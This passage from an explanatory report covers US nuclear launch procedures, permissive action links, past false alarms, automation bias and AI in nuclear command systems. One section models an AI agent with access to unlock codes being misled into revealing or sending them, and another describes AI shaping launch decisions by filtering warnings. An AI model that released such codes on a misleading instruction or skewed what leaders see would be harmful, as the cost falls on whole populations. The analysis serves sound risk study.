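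Critics worry about how many organisations are now involved. CSIS warns that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, and that they may target a company with weaker security instead of a well-defended laboratory. It recommends keeping the most sensitive information inside the laboratories. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group, wants the public to watch Livermore closely, which combines classified data, weapons experiments and powerful computers. Livermore is leading ten Genesis projects and taking part in 19 more.

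The laboratories may also come to depend on companies they do not control. Gary Grider, who runs supercomputing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on the OpenAI model. In February 2026 Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. The order arose from a dispute over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was then available across Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses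 of Anthropic's technology.

Such disputes pose less risk to the shared prototype because it uses open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall. Retrieval also makes it easier to change supplier, since a laboratory can replace the model and keep its documents, permissions and logs. A laboratory that had trained a company's model on secret files would have to train a replacement, then destroy or guard the old weights.

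## Permissive action links and the steps from order to detonation

Someone who wants to fire an existing nuclear weapon would have to get past the people and devices between a president's order and an explosion, or make them act on a false order. A stolen bomb design would not help with either. These controls are best documented for the United States.

### How an order reaches a weapon

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The process can begin when the military detects an attack and alerts the president, or when the president contacts the military unprompted (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Cold War planners designed the system to respond to a surprise attack. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates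 that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

Advisers and commanders join the president on a secure conference call. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one of those options, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait.

To order a nuclear strike, the president proves his identity to officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The code does not unlock or launch anything, though people often call it "the nuclear codes".

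The officers turn the order into an Emergency Action Message about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. The officers could send it within about a minute. The network behind such messages has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

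Each crew opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and checks its codes against those in the message. In an underground launch centre for land-based missiles, the two officers enter the plan number and the unlocking code, then turn their keys together at the set time. Their missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, the launch takes about 15 minutes and reportedly needs four people, including the captain.

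A missile warhead finishes arming only in flight, after its sensors confirm that it is moving as expected. Its firing system then sets off the conventional explosives that start the nuclear reaction.

| Step | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|
| Decision | The president; advisers can object but have no veto |
| Authentication | Command-centre officers, if the code is wrong or the order is illegal |
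| Transmission | Officers who withhold the message, or a failure of the network |
| Crew action | Crews, if the message fails their check or enough of them refuse |
| Unlocking | The lock, if the code is missing or wrong |
| Arming | Safety devices, if they do not receive the right signals |
| Firing | Only a fault in the weapon or an enemy's defences; nobody can recall a missile |

*Points at which a US missile launch could stop, based mainly on Knight-Boyle's account.*

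The human checks are weaker than they may appear from the table. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a lawful order. Officers must refuse an illegal one, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, are best placed to object because they can see whether an attack is under way. An underground launch crew knows almost nothing about why the order came. Its members are trained to presume that a properly authenticated order is legal, and the penalty for disobeying a lawful order in wartime can be death.

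Officials have sometimes tried to add their own check on a president's launch order. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, gave similar instructions near the end of President Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that nobody in the launch chain would have had to follow either set of instructions.

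Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that it was "implausible" that officers would carry out an illegal order on an ordinary day. If no attack is under way, they have time to ask the president questions and call in advisers. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more worried about a president acting erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

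### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". The two halves conflict because every lock, signature or second opinion that prevents a wrongful explosion can also fail, or take too long, when the order is real. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), who credit the idea to the political scientist Peter Feaver, explain that deterrence is thought to depend on being able to launch even after a surprise attack.

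In the 1950s the United States gave priority to ensuring that its nuclear weapons could always be used when needed, over preventing unauthorised use. It had almost no early warning and no quick way to send a president's order to the forces. In 1956 President Eisenhower therefore gave air-defence units advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach Kennedy could start a nuclear war "on his own initiative".

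From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named "Furtherance" went further. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which country had attacked. President Johnson revised the orders in October 1968, and the last known advance permission, held by the commander of North American air defence, ended in 1992. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made the change possible, so strengthening one half of the rule does not always mean weakening the other.

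The voting rule for land-based missiles shows the conflict in numbers. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. Suppose that each crew has a 1 per cent chance of trying to launch without an order, and that after a real order it has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack and turning its keys. These figures are invented and assume that the crews act independently. Two votes then allow an unauthorised launch with a probability of

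1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

| Votes needed, out of five | Chance of an unauthorised launch | Chance that a real order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 81% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 3% |

*Invented figures for one squadron, counting only the crews' votes and ignoring codes and other safeguards.*

In this example, requiring a second vote makes an unauthorised launch about fifty times less likely and lowers the chance of carrying out a real order by only 16 percentage points. Requiring all five votes would nearly eliminate unauthorised launches, but an enemy could then block a response by destroying one launch centre. The two-vote rule does little against a convincing false order, because all five crews would receive the same message and the assumption that they act independently would no longer hold.

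### Why the United States wanted a lock on the weapon

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe. American custodians were supposed to keep control of them, but inspectors from the United States who visited European airfields found that this control could be very weak. According to one account, an allied pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with ready nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

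Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that officials feared both an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy doubted that the arrangements met the US legal requirement for American control, and he halted further shipments to Europe until there were plans for locks. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the history of the locks, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the threats they guard against, but says that concern about allies was the original motivation.

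On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy decided to buy "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had set out four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stop a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon;
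2. meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards had already partly achieved the first aim, and that the new locks would deter unauthorised troops. The locks could not fully protect a seized weapon without further development, but he recommended using them because they were available quickly and cost relatively little. The complete European programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the work the government's top priority.

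Under the plan, most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened on receiving a preset number. Some older bombs and short-range missiles would temporarily rely on mechanical combination locks or on special safes for their arming parts. Wiesner had no specific device for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that troops might take close to the front line.

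He also told Kennedy that the code could be kept at any level of command. Troops would have to wait for the code if headquarters kept it, but if the American officer guarding the weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. The lock could therefore favour "never" or "always", depending on who had the code.

### The lettered categories

The current term, permissive action link (PAL), covers locks built into a weapon system or attached to it, whether they prevent arming or launching. Engineers developed several generations of PALs, which public accounts label with letters.

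| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Later versions let two people each hold half the code |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | For missiles; crews plugged in a portable device |
| Category B | Similar to A | For bombs; pilots could enter the code from some cockpits; later models limited wrong attempts |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limited wrong attempts; possibly a late version of B |
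| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted different codes for groups of weapons, training and disabling |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

*Details from open literature, which is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent; it describes no Category E.*

A short code is easy to find by trying every number, so later PALs make the weapon unusable after too many wrong entries, until specialists repair it. The Department of Defense describes two related features that only some weapons have. A command disablement system lets authorised people make a warhead inoperable without an explosion. An active protection system detects an attempt to reach critical components and damages them automatically.

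Installing PALs took longer than Kennedy's order implied. In 1974, when a conflict broke out between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had none. It took about two more years to install them, and in 1981 roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

### Protection against accidents, and the two-person rule

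A permissive action link protects against unauthorized use of a weapon. Other devices prevent a fire, crash or lightning strike from detonating it. In modern American weapons, a barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from outside sources of electricity. Electricity can pass through the barrier only by way of switches called strong links. Each strong link lets it through only after receiving a specific, complicated pattern of pulses that is extremely unlikely to occur naturally.

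One strong link responds to a pattern that represents human intent. A person must enter this pattern, and the weapon cannot store it. Another strong link responds to the weapon's trajectory. Environmental sensors, such as accelerometers, detect whether a missile warhead is going through the stages of a flight. A warhead in a burning truck should therefore not arm, even if a damaged wire sends it a stray current.

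A severe enough accident could destroy the barrier. Designers therefore add weak links, which are parts that a weapon needs to explode and that fail early under heat or impact. Designers place these parts near the strong links so that both are exposed to the same conditions. The weak link should fail first and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

The Department of Defense requires the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before it receives its enabling and arming signals. In an accident, the limit is one in a million per event. If each of two strong links has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and they fail independently, both fail with a probability of

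0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

These are design limits, and the chances are too small to measure by crashing real weapons. The calculation depends on the links failing independently. Designers therefore give them different patterns, and the weak link matters if one fire damages both. Older weapons offered less assurance. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and all but one of the safety mechanisms on one bomb reportedly failed.

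A strong link detects a pattern but cannot verify that the person who entered it had permission. An intact PAL does not make a weapon safe in a fire. The two-person rule is meant to ensure that someone is watching the person who enters the unlocking code, which requiring a code does not do. Whenever someone has authorised access to a US nuclear weapon, at least two cleared people must be present. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong, and both must have passed a screening programme for health, conduct and reliability.

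U.S. Air Force doctrine lists PALs, personnel screening and the two-person rule as separate measures. A Department of Defense directive also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for information about how vulnerable weapons are to deliberate unauthorised detonation. For the same reason, there is a case against giving one AI system both that information and a connection to weapons. Two copies of the same model would also be a poor substitute for two people, since they might make the same mistake or accept the same false instruction.

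### Forces without PALs

The United States has not put PALs on all its weapons. Its submarines long relied on procedures that required many crew members to cooperate, because capture was unlikely at sea and a code might not reach a submerged vessel after an attack. Until 1997, some crews could physically launch missiles after losing contact with the national leadership. That year, Knight-Boyle reports, the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine-launched missiles, and crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch them.

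The Department of Defense calls this "system coded control", a term that also covers controls on land-based missiles and heavy bombers. System coded control acts on the launcher or aircraft, whereas a PAL usually prevents the weapon itself from being armed. Both make a crew wait for a code, but if someone removes the weapon from its launcher, only a lock that stays with the weapon is much use.

According to most public accounts, British missile submarines have no PALs, and their crews can launch without a code from ashore. The crews can therefore carry out an order even if an attack has destroyed the government in London, but preventing an unauthorised launch depends on the officers aboard. Accounts of Soviet controls differ. One describes people watching other people, without PALs, while a former Soviet general suggested there were some technical controls.

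Outsiders can verify little of this. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls on the United States, Britain and France to say more about how they keep their weapons safe, secure and reliable. It argues that this openness could reduce risk while arms control is weakening.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns the Minuteman, an American land-based missile first deployed in 1962. Bruce Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, according to a National Park Service biography, and later researched nuclear risk. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), he recounts asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, what McNamara had believed about the missiles' locks. Blair claimed that the unlock code had been 00000000 and that every crew knew it.

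The Air Force denied this in a document prepared for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile. It also described a procedure used in the 1970s and later in which crews had to receive a code first.

Blair (2015) responded by citing Air Force manuals. A 1973 manual required crews to keep eight code switches at zero "under normal conditions". This does not prove his case, because the switches might have been set differently during a launch. The launch checklist is stronger evidence because it required a crew member to turn the switch that unlocked the missiles but had no step for entering a code first. A manual from March 1978 did include that step.

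Blair also quoted an official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes removing the unlocking code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it in a launch order. The command wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift, which weakened the two-person rule, so it needed a technical safeguard to compensate. Blair wrote that crews had already been sleeping on duty in violation of the rules.

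Given this history, crews probably did not need an outside code before 1977. The Air Force's denial may still be defensible in a narrow sense if it did not count eight zeros as a "code", but that setting would not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch without permission. The Air Force's description of procedures in the 1970s fits only the last years of the decade.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, makes a different objection, that Blair had confused PALs with other use-control systems. The correction matters for the history of PALs, because the device in question was a launch-control panel in an underground centre, but it does not contradict Blair's account of what crews could do. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (Department of Defense, 1963) records that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on Minuteman.

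### When an AI system can read the code

A six-digit code has a million possible values. Suppose a lock allows ten different guesses before it disables the weapon (the figure is invented). If the code is random, someone who knows nothing about it succeeds with a probability of

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

A twelve-digit code would reduce this to 1 in 100 billion. Neither figure applies if the person knows the code, as the Minuteman crews did in Blair's account.

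Now suppose that a military stores the code in a computer system and gives an AI agent permission to read it, perhaps to speed up the preparation of launch messages. There is no public evidence that any state has done this. Let r be the chance that an unauthorised person can get the agent to reveal the code or send it to the weapon. The chance of unlocking the weapon becomes

r + (1 − r) × 0.00001.

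If r is 1 per cent, the result is almost exactly 1 per cent, a thousand times the chance of guessing the code. Changing to a twelve-digit code would make no practical difference. Security depends on who can instruct the agent, how it checks their authority, and what it does with a misleading instruction. An agent might also send the code by mistake, even without an intruder.

A military could reduce this risk by splitting the code between two systems, as some early locks allowed two people to hold half each. If each system had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly releasing its half, the chance of both doing so would be 1 in 10,000. If one administrator could instruct both systems, the chance could be close to 1 per cent again. A PAL cannot correct for poor control of its code, but giving the agent no access to the code avoids the problem, and the agent can still carry an encrypted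 message without being able to read it.

### What a PAL can stop

PALs are most useful against a thief or a crew that has a weapon but not its code. The protection may be temporary. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A delay gives security forces time to recover the weapon, but a PAL does not protect the fissile material inside, which a thief might want more than the weapon.

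A PAL cannot stop a person who has both the code and access to the weapon. It also cannot stop a lawful but reckless order, because the president's officers would send the code with the order. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that past reforms dealt with accidents and unauthorised launches, while current proposals mostly aim to prevent an unwise first strike by a president.

Deception can bypass a permissive action link without anyone attacking the device. If a false warning, from an AI system or any other source, convinced the president that missiles were on their way, the president could give a genuine order and every code would be correct.

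## AI in nuclear warning, planning and launch

A false warning could reach a president through several parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Software already helps detect launches, analyse intelligence, plan strikes and carry messages. US commanders want AI to do more of this work, but they rule out letting it decide whether to launch.

### How much AI is already there

Experts disagree about how much AI there is in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), partly because they count different things. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades.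 Mishra and Reiner include older programs that follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Modern machine learning instead finds patterns in examples, so even its designers may struggle to explain a particular result.

Shanahan, a retired US general, probably understates what the US military intends. In March 2025 Strategic Command told Congress that it saw opportunities for adopting AI and machine learning in the "nuclear systems architecture". The government's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not mentioned AI directly.

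Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, call it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak support because the laboratories look after warheads and do not transmit launch orders. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to ordinary planning, intelligence and office work.

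### From early warning to execution

Early warning is already heavily automated. Rule-based software picks out a missile launch and its path from satellite and radar data, and human operators check the result. Pathfinder, a program at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. AI might also compare the heat from a launch with records of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors.

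An error in early warning could make leaders retaliate against an attack that had not happened, or deprive them of the few minutes they would have had to respond to a real one. Machine learning depends on examples, and nobody has data from a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to rely on test launches and simulations, so the software might perform worst during a real attack.

Intelligence analysts look for signs of danger before a launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, wanted AI to help process surveillance material and track the state of his own forces. The Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war against Iran, shows why commanders find this attractive. A US Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an earlier targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What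 is Human in Judgment?*

In the same war, a strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. US forces used AI to identify targets in that campaign, but this alone does not show that AI caused the mistake.

Some intelligence work aims to stop missiles before they are launched, an approach the US military calls "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what US forces could disable to prevent it. A wrong prediction could lead to an attack on weapons that nobody was about to fire. Accurate software could also be dangerous. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile missile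 launchers, their owners might feel pressure to strike first for fear of losing them.

For planning, Cotton mainly wanted speed. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that he told an audience in November 2024 he would rather offer a president options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*, a Spanish version of an interview with the news site DefenseScoop, quotes Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads Strategic Command, as saying that AI is helping his staff speed up decisions. A faulty plan might aim at a target that has moved or underestimate how many civilians would die. Planners who could find such a mistake in several weeks might miss it in two minutes.

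AI could also choose the route an order takes. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs US bombers and land-based missiles, wants it to find the fastest and most secure route from the president to the forces, because some channels may be compromised. A routing error could delay a real order, or an order to stop, but it could not easily create a false one if the program handled only encrypted messages. Software can do more of this work as NC3 moves from analogue to digital equipment, but Hays (2026) warns in *On the Precipice* that the change also creates new openings for cyber attack.

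Maintenance is further from a launch decision. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for its Minuteman III missile data, which TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging* says is spread across about 60 disconnected systems. An error by the AI might leave a missile out of service, but technicians would usually have time to find it.

Decision support combines warnings, intelligence and plans for senior leaders. In October 2024 Cotton said Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. An error at this stage is especially serious because it misleads the people with the authority to act.

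Execution, the steps that carry out a launch order, is the function officials say they will keep from AI. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters, said the president will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. If AI controlled this stage, no human could correct its mistakes afterward.

There is much less public information about other countries. Saltini and colleagues describe China's NC3 as much simpler than the American system and think China could add new technology quickly because it has little Cold War equipment to replace, though this is not evidence that it has done so. China probably stores most of its warheads away from their missiles, so it might have more time than the United States or Russia to discover a false alarm. The public information about Russia is mostly about Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack.

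### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice produced false counts of incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. In both years, officers compared the displays with what the satellites and radars were detecting and found no attack.

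On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen.

The officers contributed information that the faulty displays lacked. The Americans had separate sensor data, and Petrov had an idea of how a war would begin. Software that merges every sensor into one picture could weaken the first kind of check. Suppose two sensor networks each have a 1 per cent chance of a false signal and fail independently. Both will be wrong at once with a probability of

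0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the program that merges the two networks' data has a 0.1 per cent chance of displaying an attack that neither network detected, the total chance of a false warning rises to about 0.11 per cent, eleven times as high. These figures are invented, but they show why operators should still be able to see each sensor's data separately.

Even if these officers had believed their screens, nuclear war might still have been avoided, because other people would have had to make decisions and might have found the mistake. Three good outcomes are also too few to show that human checking is reliable. If officers wrongly accepted 30 per cent of false alarms, they would still have a 34 per cent chance of rejecting three in a row (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

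People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### How AI can influence a launch without controlling it

An AI system can influence a launch decision by selecting what leaders see. A president cannot read raw data from hundreds of sensors, so a person or program has to filter it. If a program leaves out the one radar that shows no attack, the president will not know to ask about it.

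The selection may happen far from any nuclear system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's army, and the summary might become part of a wider assessment that nuclear planners read. Shanahan worries that the planners would not know AI had shaped the assessment, and that one error could spread through several connected systems. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (models that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options.

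AI also changes how much time people have to question a warning. If software prepares the options four minutes sooner, the president could spend those minutes questioning whether the warning is right. But a military that gets used to faster answers may expect a faster decision, and its enemies may speed up in response. The benefit depends on whether commanders keep the saved time for scrutiny.

Neuman's comments show how narrow a human's role can become. He insisted on a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, but he said the human should "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". An officer can confirm that a message arrived intact without checking whether the attack it describes is real.

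People may also trust a machine more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Leaders already make errors of judgment in crises without AI. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) points to the misperceptions and rigid assumptions of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and says automated decision aids now make the problem harder.

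Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

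In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right and this mistake was therefore impossible. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

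The researchers think military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but they did not test this directly. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, perhaps sometimes because they were confident in their first answer. The experiment did not cover failures to act when a system gives no alert. Cadets identifying aircraft in a survey are also in a very different situation from generals facing a missile warning.

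Another result may matter more for nuclear systems. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but nobody can test NC3 software against a real nuclear attack, so an official "tested" label could give well-trained officers too much confidence in the software.

Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. If a warning system produces F false alarms in a decade and officers believe a share b of them, the expected number of false alarms they believe is

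F × b.

If there are ten false alarms and officers have a 2 per cent chance of believing each one, the expected number of believed false alarms is 0.2. If better software reduces the false alarms to one, but officers come to trust the system so much that they have a 20 per cent chance of believing it, the expected number is still 0.2. These numbers are also invented, but the example suggests that a military should measure its officers' reactions as well as the software's accuracy, for example by inserting false warnings into exercises.

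### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an American first strike killed its leaders. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the system as semi-autonomous. After someone activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

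The reported logic is therefore:

authority passes to the bunker = system active AND explosion detected AND no contact with leaders

launch = authority passes to the bunker AND the official acts.

On this account, the software determined who had the authority to launch, and a person still had to use it. That person would have had little information and could not have telephoned Moscow, because the system handed over authority only when the lines were dead. Requiring several conditions gave some protection against error, but the conditions were not independent, since one accidental nuclear explosion near a communications centre might have met two of them.

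Accounts differ on how much freedom the official had, and some popular ones describe Perimeter as fully automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, presents an automated chain of command as something Russia needs and the United States does not.

Perimeter could in principle have made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If Perimeter is certain to retaliate anyway, the leader can wait to see whether the missiles are real. That advantage depends on the leader trusting the system and on the system never acting by mistake.

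### The argument for an American version

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the aim as deterring a nuclear attack on Washington. Supporters of automation argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave leaders less time to respond. An enemy might then believe that it could kill the president, or cut communications, before anyone ordered retaliation, and an automated system would remove that hope.

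Missile submarines partly address this problem, because an enemy that destroyed Washington would still face those at sea. But American submarine crews now need a code from outside the submarine before they can launch, so the submarines deter an attack only if someone with authority survives to send the code. Lowther and McGiffin's concern is reasonable, even though their solution carries serious risks.

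One alternative to an automated system is to improve communications and give more surviving people the means to send an order. Another is to return to the Cold War practice of giving some commanders advance permission to act, but this would bring back the risks that led the government to abandon it. An automated system would carry many of the same risks and would also replace a commander's judgment with software.

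Critics also point to hacking and speed. An attacker might trick an automated system into starting a war, or disable it before a real attack. In 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use.

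### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. When both sides have nuclear weapons, a threat to use them is hard to believe, because the country that carried it out would probably be destroyed in return. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A computer that launches automatically could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, by removing the government's option to back down.

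Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invaded Estonia and President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the UK or other European members of NATO if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

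| | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both versions |
| Support for a NATO attack | Lower | No statistically significant change | About 9 points lower |
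| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

*Effect of an automated threat compared with one under Putin's control, from Schwartz and Horowitz.*

In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed a NATO attack when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. The second study used milder wording that did not say a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but there was no longer clear evidence that it changed their support for an attack.

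Members of Parliament were less willing to attack under an automated threat, although they did not think nuclear use was any more likely. This does not fit the simple theory that automation deters by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they had an easier excuse for backing down because the machine was unprecedented.

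The effect among politicians was also small in absolute terms, since nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten or eleven. Each politician read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this is not a serious problem.

In a real crisis, a government might not know whether the machine existed or was switched on. Russia would have a reason to claim that nobody could stop it while secretly keeping a way to stop it, and NATO would have a reason to suspect a bluff. The experiments removed this doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat. They are evidence that automation might tempt a leader who wants to intimidate others, but they do not show that the threat would succeed. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems.

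### Using AI as one adviser among several

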